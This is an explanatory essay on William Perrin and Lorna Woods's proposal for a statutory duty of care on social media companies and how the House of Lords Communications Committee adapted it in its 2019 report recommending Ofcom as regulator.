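# Carnegie UK's duty-of-care evidence and the House of Lords report "Regulating in a digital world" (2019)

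## The inquiry and how the duty of care came before it

A statutory duty of care is a duty, set out in an Act of Parliament, to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to particular people. Employers in Britain owe one to their staff. In 2018 Lorna Woods, professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former Cabinet Office official, proposed that large social media companies should owe one to their users, with a regulator to enforce it. They developed the plan with the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, and that May submitted it to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications, which was examining whether the internet needed new regulation. The committee's report, *Regulating in a digital world*, published on 9 March 2019, recommended a duty of care enforced by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. It also recommended a new body to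 co-ordinate existing regulators.

### What a Lords committee can do

The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. It appoints some of its members to select committees, which carry out functions on its behalf. According to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*, an order of appointment sets each committee's remit, powers and membership. Some committees dissolve after finishing one task, but the Communications Committee was one of those that continue from session to session. It had a broad remit to look at communications and broadcasting policy and to draw Parliament's attention to areas of concern. It had thirteen members, and its chair was Lord Gilbert of Panteg.

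UK Parliament's *Lords select committees* describes the standard steps of an inquiry. The committee takes evidence, studies it in private and agrees a report. The government then responds, and the House may hold a debate. None of these steps changes the law, and ministers can accept, weaken or reject a recommendation.

The House of Lords Procedure Committee noted in March 2018 that the government aims to respond to committee reports within two months. This undertaking forms part of the Osmotherly Rules, the guidance for departments on dealing with select committees. However, the government has "no obligation" to respond, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the European Union Committee*, a procedural note about a different Lords committee. In a March 2026 written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), the Leader of the House,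 Baroness Smith of Basildon, said the government had missed the recommended response time for 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024.

### The questions the committee asked

The committee issued the call for evidence for its inquiry, "The Internet: to regulate or not to regulate?", on 29 March 2018 and later reprinted it as an appendix to *Regulating in a digital world*. The committee asked how regulation could be improved, including through better self-regulation, and whether the internet needed a new framework or the general law was adequate. By then, the government had published a green paper on internet safety in October 2017 and a Digital Charter in January 2018, and had said it would consider the legal liability of platforms for the content their users share.

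The committee put nine questions to witnesses. The first was whether specific regulation of the internet was needed, desirable or possible, and the second was what legal liability platforms should bear for the content they host. Others covered the fairness of moderation and how users could challenge it, the part users should play in setting community standards, and the measures platforms should adopt to keep people safe while protecting freedom of expression. The rest covered personal data, the transparency of algorithms, the dominance of a few companies and the effect of leaving the European Union. No question mentioned a duty of care. The liability question, as worded, was about how far a platform should answer for other people's posts, and Woods and Perrin would decline to argue their case in those terms.

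Written submissions were due by 11 May 2018, and the committee received more than 100. It planned to hear witnesses from April to September and to report towards the end of the year, but hearings ran on until January 2019 and the report came out in March. The report dates the oral evidence from July 2018, which must be a slip, since the first hearing took place in April. Andrew Murray, a professor of law at the London School of Economics, was the committee's specialist adviser. LSE's *Regulating in a digital world* (2019), a news item with the same title as the report, dates his appointment to almost a year before March 2019, so he advised the committee from about the start of the inquiry to its end.

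### The law the committee started from

In 2018 platforms largely policed themselves. Criminal and civil law applied to what people posted. The Malicious Communications Act 1988, for example, covers threatening messages sent by post or online. But no regulator was responsible for user-generated content specifically. Ofcom regulated broadcasting, telecoms and "TV-like" on-demand services. Companies wrote their own community standards for what users could post and decided how to apply them. The committee called this self-regulation, and contrasted it with co-regulation, in which a public regulator delegates daily enforcement to an industry body, as Ofcom does with the Advertising Standards Authority for broadcast advertising.

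The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), usually called the e-Commerce Directive, underpinned self-regulation. The UK put it into effect through regulations in 2002. The directive shields online intermediaries from liability for passing information along a network, caching it temporarily, and hosting it. Social media companies rely mostly on the protection for hosting. Under article 14, a host is not liable for information that a user has stored with it so long as the host has no actual knowledge of anything illegal. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that would make the illegality apparent. Once it does know, it keeps its protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it.

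This hosting exemption produces a system called notice and takedown, in which a platform has a legal reason to look at a post once someone reports it. A platform can therefore carry an enormous volume of material without checking it first, and the person the material hurts has to keep watch for it and persuade the company to act.

The exemption applies to an activity rather than a company, so a firm may have it for one part of its business and lose it for another. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, a case the House of Lords Communications Committee cited, the court held that a marketplace that promoted infringing goods or optimised their presentation had taken an active role and could not rely on article 14. Services that choose what each user sees might face the same argument. Courts can also order a host to end or prevent an infringement, whether or not the host knew about it.

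Article 15 separately protects intermediaries by barring member states from placing them under a general obligation to monitor what they carry or look for signs of illegal activity. A law requiring Facebook to check every post for crime would breach it, although the directive's preamble allows monitoring obligations "in a specific case". The UK never wrote article 15 into its 2002 regulations, but British courts had recognised the rule. The committee therefore thought it would probably survive Brexit, but accepted that only a court could settle the matter.

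A good deal of the later argument rests on recital 48. A recital is a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but makes no rule of its own. This one leaves member states free to require hosts to apply duties of care, specified in national law, "in order to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activities". The committee's paraphrase, that the directive does not preclude states from developing a duty of care, is wider than the text. The committee itself stressed that much of what worried it, such as bullying, abuse and political misinformation, may be legal, and recital 48 does not directly support a duty to prevent legal harms. That duty needs a different argument, which Woods and Perrin gave in a few lines. They argued that the exemption concerns liability for other people's content, not a company's duty to run its own service carefully. That seems a fair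 reading of article 14, but article 15 would still stop a regulator from enforcing such a duty by demanding blanket monitoring.

### Two older duties of care

English law had duties of care long before anyone suggested one for social media. Courts developed some of them, and others come from statute. A person under such a duty must take care over a particular activity as it affects particular people, and faces legal consequences if they fail to and someone is harmed. They must take enough care, but are not required to prevent every harm.

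The *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957* applies to whoever controls premises, such as a shop or theme park. The occupier owes every lawful visitor a "common duty of care", which means taking whatever care is reasonable in all the circumstances to keep the visitor reasonably safe while using the place for the purpose of the visit. The Act gives examples of how to weigh the circumstances rather than a list of hazards. An occupier must expect children to be less careful than adults. A warning sign beside a broken stair does not excuse the occupier unless it is enough to make the visitor reasonably safe. An occupier owes no duty for risks that the visitor willingly accepted. The duty is part of tort law, so an injured visitor's usual remedy is to sue afterwards.

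The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* focuses more on preventing harm. Every employer must protect the health, safety and welfare of its staff at work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". This includes providing safe systems of work, training, supervision and an up-to-date written safety policy. Employers owe a related duty to outsiders whom their business may put at risk, and anyone who designs equipment for use at work must test it and make it safe when properly used. A public regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, supervises compliance and can act before anyone has been injured.

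Woods and Perrin took from the 1957 Act the idea that a company providing a place for the public bears some responsibility for the people in it, and from the 1974 Act a way for a regulator to hold an organisation to a general standard without dictating every step. Their later paper, *Online harm reduction*, still cited the duties of occupiers and employers together as the model. The comparison is imperfect because both Acts are mainly about bodily safety, whereas much of the harm on social media comes from what users say to one another. A bar owner has to repair unsafe stairs but is not normally responsible for what customers say to each other.

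### Woods, Perrin and the Carnegie UK Trust

Woods started out as a solicitor in the City of London and specialised in telecoms, media and technology law before becoming an academic. Perrin's work on technology policy went back to the 1990s. He played a leading part in setting up Ofcom and later ran a technology start-up. In their submission, *House of Lords Communications Committee Inquiry*, Woods and Perrin (2018) explained that they approached the Carnegie UK Trust in January 2018 and offered to do the work unpaid. Carnegie, which had a digital policy programme and a wider interest in national wellbeing, published their drafts as a series of blog posts, with a final report to follow that summer.

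Woods and Perrin also said that the views were their own "and not any other body". "Carnegie UK's evidence" is therefore a convenient but slightly misleading label, and "the Woods and Perrin proposal" is safer. Carnegie took the project on, published it and lent it a name that people in public policy recognised. It did not commission the idea or put it to the committee as the trust's own position, and its web page for the submission lists Woods and Perrin as the authors. The confusion is understandable, because they called their scheme the "Carnegie Proposal" in their submission's opening paragraph, and the committee described Perrin as being "of the Carnegie UK Trust".

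### The hearing of 24 April 2018

The committee held its first public hearing before the deadline for written evidence. Its witnesses were Woods; Victoria Nash, deputy director of the Oxford Internet Institute; and Christopher Marsden, professor of internet law at the University of Sussex. The House of Lords Communications Committee's transcript, *The internet* (2018), records ten members present. Woods believed Perrin was in the audience.

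Nash said the internet did not need a new regulatory regime, or at least not yet. She had declared that her institute received money from some social media companies, and far more from government. She said the evidence of harm, particularly to children, was often inconclusive, and she wanted to see clear instances of harm, and measures that would address them, before Parliament legislated. She thought there should be an independent check on how companies applied the rules they already had. Woods was sceptical of self-regulation. She also worried that, without effective ways to complain, the country relied too heavily on criminal law, and gave as an example the "Twitter joke trial", a prosecution over a tweet. Marsden reminded members that the internet would change even if they did nothing, because the companies would go on shaping it. He specialised in co-regulation and had devised a scale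 for it, from zero, where engineers set technical standards among themselves, to twelve, where an Act of Parliament formalises the arrangement.

Lord Gordon of Strathblane then raised liability, asking whether platforms were publishers, mere conduits or something in between. Nash still saw them as conduits. She accepted that they had a heavier responsibility for images of child abuse, where the proven harm was great enough to justify some wrongful blocking, but feared that extending that responsibility to other content would block legitimate political speech. The Bishop of Chelmsford pressed her on why platforms should not filter more rigorously and let people appeal if their posts were wrongly blocked. Nash replied that the technology was not good enough, and described a Cardiff University project on hate speech in which even the panel of human experts agreed only 75 or 80 per cent of the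 time.

Woods wanted to avoid Lord Gordon's choice altogether. Platforms provide a space, she said, "like a pub, a park or a shopping centre", and the law might look at what it expects of people who provide spaces. Lord Gordon inferred that health and safety would apply. Woods agreed, and said that she and Perrin were thinking about the "systemic level", meaning whether a company had made its service reasonably safe overall. A firm might, for instance, stop developing algorithms that push extremist videos up the autoplay list. She admitted that the line between system and content was not clear-cut, and left open whether a platform that learns of a harmful post and does nothing is still immune, or whether its inaction is the sign of a bad system.

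Marsden saw a drawback in each of Parliament's three options, which were to leave platforms alone, regulate all of them or regulate only the dominant ones. He thought that regulating all platforms would make it harder for new firms to enter the market, and that regulating only the dominant ones would miss some very unpleasant smaller sites. He did not propose a liability rule of his own.

All three wanted more independent auditing of what platforms did, but they agreed less about law. Nash and Woods in particular disagreed about how much proof Parliament needed before it acted and how much damage a bad law might do. Nash would have tried the government's proposed code of conduct first and moved to firmer regulation only if it failed. Woods thought Britain's long experience of regulating public communication showed that a balance could be found, saying "it is possible and we should try".

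The written evidence arose from an exchange about halfway through the session. Baroness Kidron, who campaigned on children's rights online, asked whether regulation had to deal with the design of services as well as their content. Woods answered that her project was examining this, including the ways platforms nudge people to stay, and offered to send an outline. Lord Gilbert, the chairman, said the committee would find it very useful, and at the end he asked all three witnesses to send in the material they had mentioned. The submission's headnote mentions the chairman's request to Woods for a note but not her earlier offer.

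Woods had not used the phrase "duty of care" in the hearing. The phrase appeared in the title of a Carnegie blog post on 8 May. Three days later, on the last day for submissions, she and Perrin sent the committee a summary of their scheme and a full first draft.

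## What Woods and Perrin proposed in writing

In their written evidence (IRN0047), Woods and Perrin surveyed how Britain regulates telecoms, personal data, workplaces and pollution, and borrowed from each. They rejected telecoms regulation as the overall model, partly because it lets the regulator shut down an operator and partly because it sets conditions from the top down, which they thought too rigid for services that change so fast.

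### A public place instead of a publisher

Woods and Perrin repeated the comparison Woods had made at the hearing, describing a social network as a public place, "like an office, bar, or theme park", rather than a publisher. A publisher chooses each article and answers for it, whereas the owner of a theme park controls the layout, the rides and the number of staff but not what visitors do, and must take reasonable steps to make the park safe. The company running the network would decide how to meet its duty of care, and a regulator would judge whether its efforts were reasonable. Woods and Perrin expected such a general duty to last because, they said, the 1974 Act still worked in workplaces very different from those of 1974.

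Woods and Perrin also argued on economic grounds that social media companies had designed their services and grown on the assumption that society would bear the cost of any harm. Such a cost is called external because the business imposes it on other people and does not pay it itself, as when a factory pollutes a river. A duty of care would make the companies pay for prevention, on the principle that the polluter pays. Woods and Perrin added that users did not understand what they were giving up for a free service, citing research by the think tank Doteveryone which found that 62 per cent of people did not realise social media companies make money from data. This is a separate problem, since a user who understood the exchange could still be bullied. Woods and Perrin gave no figure for the cost of harm, and said they wanted a full analysis of how the market was failing.

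### Whether the duty carries over to speech

That October, Graham Smith, an internet lawyer who writes the Cyberleagle blog, checked the comparison against the case law. Smith (2018) argued in *Take care with that social media duty of care* that an occupier's duty concerns what people do on the premises, not what they say, and covers only personal injury and property damage. Even the duty to protect one visitor from another is narrow. In *Everett v Comojo*, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty of care but had not breached it, because nothing had suggested that the guest would turn violent. Reading Football Club did lose a case, after visiting fans broke concrete off its dilapidated terraces and injured a policeman with it. Fans had done the same at that ground less than four months earlier. In both cases the danger was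 physical and came from something specific to the place, either the alcohol or the loose concrete.

Smith thought the economic argument had the same flaw. It is fair for a railway to pay for damage caused by sparks from its engines, but what its passengers say to each other is not a cost the railway produces.

The harm words do is also harder to predict than the harm from physical hazards, because it depends on who reads them. A platform under the proposed duty would have to guess how strangers might react. Smith argued that platforms would suppress more legitimate speech if the law set a lower threshold of harm. He cited *Rhodes v OPO*, in which the Supreme Court allowed an author to publish a graphic account of the abuse he had suffered as a child, despite a claim that reading it would harm his own child.

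Woods and Perrin took up the same difficulty in *Online harm reduction* in April 2019. They accepted that courts seldom hold anyone liable for what third parties do, and are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness. They saw this as a reason to legislate, since a statute could settle whether the duty existed and which harms it covered. They pointed out that the criminal law had already begun to recognise emotional harm in offences such as stalking and coercive behaviour. They also argued that everything on a platform results from corporate decisions about software, terms of service and staffing. This overstates the case, because users decide what to write, although the platform decides who sees it and who can reply.

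Smith seems right about the existing law. The analogy cannot show that Parliament would only be extending an existing rule online, and Smith (2019) was still warning the following March, in *A ten point rule of law test*, that such a duty would almost certainly go well beyond any comparable offline one. But Parliament can create a duty with no offline equivalent if the harm is serious enough and the company is sufficiently involved in it. The case for doing so is strongest for features the company builds, such as one that lets adult strangers message children, and Smith himself accepted that grooming is a safety matter. The case is weakest for an insult that one adult writes to another.

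### Which services and which harms

A service would fall under the duty if it met four tests. It had to have a strong element of two-way or multiway communication, display users' own material publicly or to a large audience, and have more than about 1,000,000 users in the UK. It also could not already be subject to detailed regulation, as the traditional media were. Woods and Perrin expected at least ten services to qualify: Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Instagram, Twitch, Snapchat, Musical.ly, Reddit, Pinterest and LinkedIn. They later dropped the user threshold in *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019).

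The regulator would draw up the official list, because Woods and Perrin thought that letting ministers choose who was on it would endanger free speech. Companies that met the tests would have to notify the regulator, and failing to would be an offence. A company could challenge its inclusion in court. The scheme would not cover blogs. Few internet forums had a million members, and Woods and Perrin believed that those few had grown so large through responsible moderation, but they cited no evidence.

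Parliament would name the main harms in the Act, in general terms. The written evidence has six groups:

- **Harmful threats**, including intimidation, threats to kill and hate crime, which Woods and Perrin would have extended to misogyny.
- **Economic harm**, such as financial misconduct and abuse of intellectual property.
- **Harm to national security**, from terrorism, violent extremism and state-sponsored cyber warfare.
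- **Emotional harm**, including harm to people at risk of suicide, anorexia or mental illness.
- **Harm to young people**, such as bullying, grooming and exposure to disturbing material.
- **Harm to justice and democracy**, such as intimidating people in politics or undermining a criminal trial.

Some of these were already crimes, and the duty was meant to make companies act before behaviour became criminal. For emotional harm, Woods and Perrin wanted companies to step in before a user's distress amounted to a recognised psychiatric injury, which they described as the criminal threshold. They gave the example of many people abusing one person at once. Each message might be lawful on its own, so a rule about individual posts would miss the harm. The target has little hope of dealing with hundreds of senders, but the company can detect the pattern and slow it down.

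The last group fits the scheme less well, because a duty of care protects particular people and it is hard to say to whom a company would owe a duty to protect democracy. Woods and Perrin acknowledged in *Online harm reduction* that this group concerned society as a whole.

Companies would also have a general duty to design their services to be safe, to guard against harms nobody had foreseen. What counted as safe would depend on the users. A service open to everyone should tolerate very little harmful behaviour, while a forum for football fans might reasonably allow language that would be harmful on a family service.

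### The harm reduction cycle

The regulator would enforce the duty mainly through a repeated process of measurement and planning, which Woods and Perrin called the harm reduction cycle. It has five steps:

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring the scope, quantity and impact of harms, and consults the public and the companies on it. The template covers at least the harms named in the Act.
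2. Each company uses the template to survey its own service and publishes the results. These are its baseline.
3. The company publishes a plan. It lists what the company has already done and what it intends to do, with an estimate of when the effects will be measurable and a forecast of how far each harm will fall.
4. The regulator invites comments on the plan from the public and tells the company whether it thinks the plan is good enough. The company carries out the work.
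5. After enough time for the changes to take effect, the company measures again, and the cycle repeats.

If harm had not fallen, the company would have to write a new plan, and the regulator could conclude that it was in breach of its duty. If harm had fallen, the next plan would build on what worked. The company would not have to accept every suggestion from users and charities, but the regulator would consider the company's responses when judging whether it had acted reasonably.

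A company's plan could rely on measures other than deleting posts. The company could give users better tools to block others in advance, set up areas with different rules on language, improve its complaints system, or check whether its own design nudged people towards bad behaviour.

Musical.ly, an app where teenagers shared lip-synching videos, shows how this might have worked. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, merged it into TikTok in August 2018. Woods and Perrin cited a Channel 4 News report that it had 2.5 million UK members, well over the threshold. Its users posted videos publicly and responded to one another, and no detailed regime covered it. They called it high risk because it was aimed at young people, who used it on their phones away from their parents, and because its companion service, Live.ly, let them broadcast their lives with few meaningful parental controls. There were also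 convincing reports of harm.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Musical.ly checks a random sample of 10,000 live broadcasts by users under 16 and finds sexually explicit messages from strangers in 300 of them. It publishes a baseline of 3 per cent. In its plan, the company says it has already switched off strangers' messages for young users by default, will add age checks within six months, and expects the rate to halve in a year. If a second sample contains 310 cases, the plan has failed. Musical.ly must write another, and the regulator can consider a formal notice or a fine. If the second sample contains 270 cases, the rate appears to have fallen to 2.7 per cent, but a difference this small could easily be chance with samples of this size. Woods and Perrin did not say how large a fall would satisfy the duty.

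### Whether harm can be measured

The cycle depends on measures that rise when harm rises. In May 2018 Woods and Perrin offered little evidence that such measures were available, noting only that Ofcom and other media regulators had combined quantitative and qualitative analysis for decades. By October they were more cautious, telling a House of Commons committee that studies often found a correlation between heavy screen use and poor mental health, but that causation was much harder to prove. Their best evidence was a survey of 1,600 people by Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. They said that even in this survey, users' reports probably differed from their experiences.

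Woods and Perrin relied on the precautionary principle, which lets a government act before the science is settled if it has good reason to expect harm. Smith objected to applying this principle to speech because, unlike keeping a chemical out of a river, it stops people from reading words before anyone has decided whether those words are unlawful. Although the principle justifies starting the harm reduction cycle, it does not improve the cycle's measurements.

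*Online harm reduction* has a more practical answer. Companies would use sampling to count "artefacts", meaning types of content or system features that the regulator's code treated as likely to be harmful, instead of trying to measure the effect on each user. The Musical.ly example suggests this is feasible, but it measures exposure to risk, and a fall in exposure means a fall in harm only if the regulator has chosen the right things to count. It also works better for some harms than others. Reviewers can agree fairly easily on whether a stranger has sent a child a sexual message. Emotional harm depends much more on context, and a company could improve its score simply by deleting more lawful posts.

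### The hosting exemption and free speech

Woods and Perrin argued that the hosting exemption does not cover how a company runs its own service. But the exemption is for neutral hosts, and a company that began looking for harmful posts under their plan might no longer count as neutral and so lose the exemption. Woods and Perrin replied that many possible measures would not have this effect. They added that the European Commission had suggested companies should not become liable merely for taking proactive steps against hate speech and similar material. After Brexit, they said, the UK could also write an explicit "good Samaritan" defence into law. They also doubted that all the companies were neutral to begin with.

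The ban on general monitoring in article 15 is a firmer limit. Smith observed that it would be lawful to require services to give users an emergency button, but not to screen their messages. Sampling was meant to keep the cycle within that limit, though Woods and Perrin conceded in *Online harm reduction* that the boundary between specific and general monitoring was unclear.

On free speech, Woods and Perrin argued that the regulator "must not be a censor". It would penalise bad systems rather than bad opinions, and would not rule on individual posts. Because only the largest services were covered and each could set its own standards, speech that was unwelcome on one platform could move to another. They later argued that the scheme was content-neutral and therefore likely to be a proportionate restriction under the European Convention on Human Rights. The claim of neutrality is hard to accept,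 because a regulator that measures hate, extremism and misogyny has to decide what counts as each, and companies will remove posts accordingly. Woods and Perrin did want appeals and better complaints systems, but Smith pointed out that an appeal protects only the person who posted. If that person does not appeal, the post stays down and other people cannot read it.

### Penalties

The regulator could fine a company up to €20 million or, if higher, 4 per cent of its annual global turnover, limits taken from data protection law. It could also issue an enforcement notice telling a company to stop doing something, or accept a binding promise to reduce a harm. An adverse publicity order would make the company display its offence on the screen most visible to users. Woods and Perrin cited a study of British financial firms in which the damage to reputation was nine times the impact of the fine.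 They also suggested that directors meet victims face to face.

Users could also sue, but only over a systemic failure. A person who had received one abusive message would have no claim under the duty for that alone, but would keep existing rights, such as the right to sue for defamation. Carnegie UK's *Internet Harm Reduction*, a summary of the January 2019 revision, says instead that individuals would have no right of action.

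Woods and Perrin left open whether a court should be able to send a director to prison or block a service. They imagined a company that ignored warnings about a design flaw, which people then exploited to start a riot, and a teen video service that repeatedly failed to provide parental controls or age checks, leading to sexual harm to hundreds of young people. Health and safety law allows prison sentences in extreme cases, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 allowed a regulator to have pornography sites blocked for failing to check ages. But blocking a general platform would silence millions of users who had done nothing wrong. Woods and Perrin thought both powers were hard to reconcile with free speech and called for further debate.

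### Why Ofcom

A duty of care does not always need a regulator. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 has none, and an injured visitor can sue the occupier. Woods and Perrin thought social media users were more like employees, who are too weak to take on a large company alone and have the Health and Safety Executive to do it for them. They doubted that self-regulation would work, because the industry's interests differed from the public's.

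They wanted to use an existing regulator because creating one is slow. The government first proposed Ofcom in December 2000, and Ofcom did not start work until 29 December 2003, at a cost of £120 million in 2018 prices. They considered four candidates:

| Body | Woods and Perrin's assessment |
|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Strong record on managing risk, and over 800 scientists and analysts, but no deep experience of online industries |
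| British Board of Film Classification | Already busy with age checks for pornography, whose launch date had slipped |
| Advertising Standards Authority | Some online work, but focused on advertising, and the new task could damage its main job |
| Ofcom | About 15 years' experience of digital issues, including protecting children in broadcasting, and used to dealing with multinationals |

Ofcom had 790 staff and an annual income of £110–120 million, so Woods and Perrin thought it could absorb a new unit without being destabilised. They estimated the extra cost in the low tens of millions of pounds a year, to be funded by a planned tax on internet companies' revenues. Perrin had helped to create Ofcom, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but the argument about speed still holds.

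Speed was also the reason Woods and Perrin proposed a short bill. They guessed that six sections containing about thirty clauses would be enough, compared with 411 sections in the Communications Act 2003. The duty and the list of harms would take fewer than ten clauses, safe design a couple more, and the rest would define the services and give Ofcom its powers and funding. The bill could be this short only because it left Ofcom the hardest work, deciding what each harm meant and how to measure it. They suggested that a backbench MP or a peer could introduce the bill if the government would not, and they were thinking of drafting it themselves.

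## What the committee recommended and where each part came from

The House of Lords Communications Committee discussed the duty of care in the fifth chapter of its report. It had just concluded that notice and takedown was no longer an adequate way to regulate content, and was now considering material that is harmful but not necessarily illegal. Its main example was the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who took her own life in 2017 after seeing graphic images of self-harm on Instagram. The government was then considering a voluntary code of practice, transparency reports and a levy on social media companies.

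### From the evidence to the recommendation

The committee presented the duty of care as Woods and Perrin's idea and explained it largely in their words. It repeated their comparison with a public place and their case for a regulator. It also described the harm reduction cycle, but only as a way for the regulator, industry and civil society to monitor harms and establish best practice. It left out the published plans and repeated measurements that would show whether a company had succeeded.

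Woods and Perrin had written that a victim's right to redress "should only be in respect of systemic failures", but the committee changed the meaning of these words by applying them to any action against a company. The new meaning fits the rest of Woods and Perrin's plan, but it obscures that in May 2018 they wanted users to be able to sue. The committee mentioned the right to sue only in a footnote, which recorded that Woods and Perrin had since dropped it.

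The committee then connected the duty to two ideas of its own. One was parity, the first of its ten principles for regulation, which calls for equivalent outcomes online and offline. The committee argued that because owners of physical places owe their visitors a duty of care, owners of online services should owe one too. Graham Smith's reading of the case law weakens this argument, because it suggests parity could equally mean having no duty over insults. Witnesses had also warned the committee about parity in general. Myles Jackman of the Open Rights Group thought it wrong to demand that rules work exactly the same online as offline. LINX, an association of network operators, complained that people who invoke parity often want private companies to enforce restrictions without the courts that would weigh competing interests offline.

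The other idea was that rules should set an outcome and let companies work out how to reach it. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, had told the committee that this approach suits a fast-moving field, while admitting that many businesses prefer the certainty of detailed rules. Woods and Perrin had described duties of care in much the same way, and the committee quoted them to show that such duties fit this approach. For the precautionary principle, however, it quoted the think tank Doteveryone, whose version requires companies to prove that their practices are reasonably safe.

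Four of the remaining nine principles were privacy, openness, transparency and accountability. Others called for services to be ethically designed, to take account of childhood, and to respect equality and human rights, and one was about educating the public and raising awareness. The last combined democratic accountability, proportionality and an evidence-based approach.

In paragraph 205, the committee proposed a duty of care for online services that "host and curate" content which the public can openly upload and access. The aim was "a culture of risk management" in the design and running of services. In paragraph 206, it added that the duty needed a regulator with "a full set of enforcement powers". The committee said Ofcom should take on the job "in the first instance" because the problem was urgent, though a new regulator might be necessary in time. It noted that Ofcom already surveyed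 digital literacy and had experience of weighing inappropriate content against freedom of expression.

### Three versions of the duty

Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) published a revised version of Woods and Perrin's plan on 28 January, about four weeks before the committee's report went to print. The committee cited the revision but took most of its quotations from the 2018 evidence.

| | Woods and Perrin, May 2018 | Woods and Perrin, January 2019 | Committee, March 2019 |
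|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | About 1,000,000 UK users | None | None stated |
| Messaging groups | Mostly excluded as private | Large or public groups included | Not mentioned; content must be openly accessible |
| Search engines and YouTube | YouTube included; general search engines excluded | YouTube included; general search engines left open | YouTube fits the wording; general search engines probably do not |
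| Right to sue | Yes, for systemic failure | No; selected groups could complain to the regulator | Not mentioned |
| Types of harm | Six groups, including crimes | A similar list, open to additions, and harm to non-users | No list |
| Sanctions | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, notices, publicity orders | Large fines, and possibly personal fines for directors | "A full set of enforcement powers" |
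| Regulator | Ofcom | Ofcom favoured | Ofcom "in the first instance" |

Woods and Perrin dropped the size threshold after people they consulted pointed out that a child could come to terrible harm on a small network. They noted that even the smallest sandwich shop must follow food hygiene rules, and that several large services had grown from badly designed small ones. The regulator would still expect less of a start-up than of Facebook.

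Woods and Perrin changed their view of messaging because groups were no longer limited to families and friends. Telegram allowed groups of up to 100,000 people, and strangers could find and join some groups on other services. They still regarded one-to-one messages as private. They also extended the duty of care to cover people who do not use a service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never joined. They modelled this on the employer's duty to outsiders in the 1974 Act.

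Carnegie UK dropped the right to sue from its proposal, partly because few people could afford to use it and partly because a claimant would have to prove that the company's failure had caused the injury. It proposed instead that nominated advocacy groups could bring a "super-complaint" to the regulator. It was more tentative about fining directors personally, because directors often insure against fines and many of the companies were based abroad.

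The committee described most of these changes correctly, but it wrongly said that Woods and Perrin had left open whether search engines, "including YouTube", would be covered. Woods and Perrin wrote that YouTube "would be covered", and were undecided only about general search engines such as Google. The mistake makes little practical difference, because YouTube plainly hosts and curates videos that anyone can upload and watch.

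### What the committee left open

The House of Lords Communications Committee did not define "host and curate". A site that recommends posts to each user surely curates them, but a message board that lists posts by date may not. The committee was probably thinking of its own discussion of the e-Commerce Directive, where it argued that platforms had become more than simple hosts because they choose what people see. In its summary, though, the committee dropped "curate" and recommended the duty for services that host user-generated content. It also said there that Ofcom should enforce the duty "particularly in respect of children and the vulnerable", words that do not appear in paragraphs 205 and 206.

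The word "openly" causes a similar problem for messaging. A WhatsApp group that anyone can find and join might count, but a closed group of 200 people would not. The committee knew such groups could be dangerous, because it described how people had used third-party apps to find WhatsApp groups that traded images of child abuse.

The committee also did not say which harms a company must prevent, to whom it owes the duty or how much care is enough. Earlier in the chapter, it listed the harms that concerned it, including bullying, economic harm, harm to national security and harm to democracy. The list closely resembles Woods and Perrin's, although the committee did not credit them. The recommendation does not include any of the listed harms. It also leaves out the harm reduction cycle, so Ofcom would have had to enforce the duty without a set method for judging whether a company was complying.

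Ofcom had already raised this difficulty. At a hearing in October 2018, Kevin Bakhurst, who ran its content and media policy, told the House of Lords Communications Committee that the duty of care was "a really interesting idea". But he said that the Health and Safety Executive was a very big organisation, and he was unsure whether its approach would work online. His colleague Yih-Choung Teh thought Parliament would probably need to be precise about the harms. Lord Goodlad, a committee member, had just made a similar point about the duty itself. None of this appears in the committee's discussion of the duty.

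It is also unclear whether the duty covers illegal content. The committee set out three categories of content in a table:

- **Illegal content**, such as terrorist material and threats of violence.
- **Harmful content**, which is legal but unsuitable for children, promotes violence or self-harm, or amounts to cyberbullying.
- **Anti-social content**, which is indecent, disturbing or misleading.

It listed the duty of care only under harmful content. For illegal content, it said the directive would need further consideration after Brexit. Yet paragraph 205 begins with the complaint that technology companies provide venues for illegal content, abuse, bullying and fake news, and the recommendation that follows does not exclude illegal content.

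The wording of the recommendation seems the better guide, because limiting the duty to lawful harm would have strange results. Instagram would have to design its service to reduce lawful bullying, but could wait for someone to report a death threat before acting. A duty this narrow would also lose the support of recital 48 and leave out the crimes that Woods and Perrin had deliberately included.

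### A larger role for Ofcom

Immediately after the duty of care, the committee made separate recommendations about moderation. It said Ofcom should consider appeals against moderation decisions, check whether companies uphold their own community standards, and fine companies that persistently break their terms of use.

Hearing appeals over content moderation would take Ofcom closer to individual posts than Woods and Perrin had intended. They had mentioned an independent appeals panel, without saying what it would hear. Ofcom would have to look at a photograph to decide whether Facebook had wrongly removed it. Such appeals might protect users from careless moderators, but they would also require a public body to judge individual disputes about speech.

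The committee also wanted the industry and Ofcom to devise labels for websites and apps, similar to film classifications, so that people could choose between strict and relaxed platforms. Woods and Perrin had suggested a similar measure, a harm rating on a service's most prominent screen, but the committee did not cite them for it.

### The objections

Many witnesses worried about free speech. Paul Bernal, a legal academic, warned of "a very slippery slope" on which platforms would become reluctant to host anything controversial. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, feared that platforms would remove too much and would have to decide whether content was legal, which it said they were badly equipped to do. Its argument concerned liability for content rather than a duty of care, but a company facing a large fine for a careless system has some of the same reasons to delete content.

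Germany's Network Enforcement Act already gave large platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content, with fines of up to €50 million. Soon after the law took effect, Twitter suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for two days for parodying a far-right politician. The committee's duty of care had no such deadline, though the committee did want platforms to be quicker to remove content that broke the law or their own standards.

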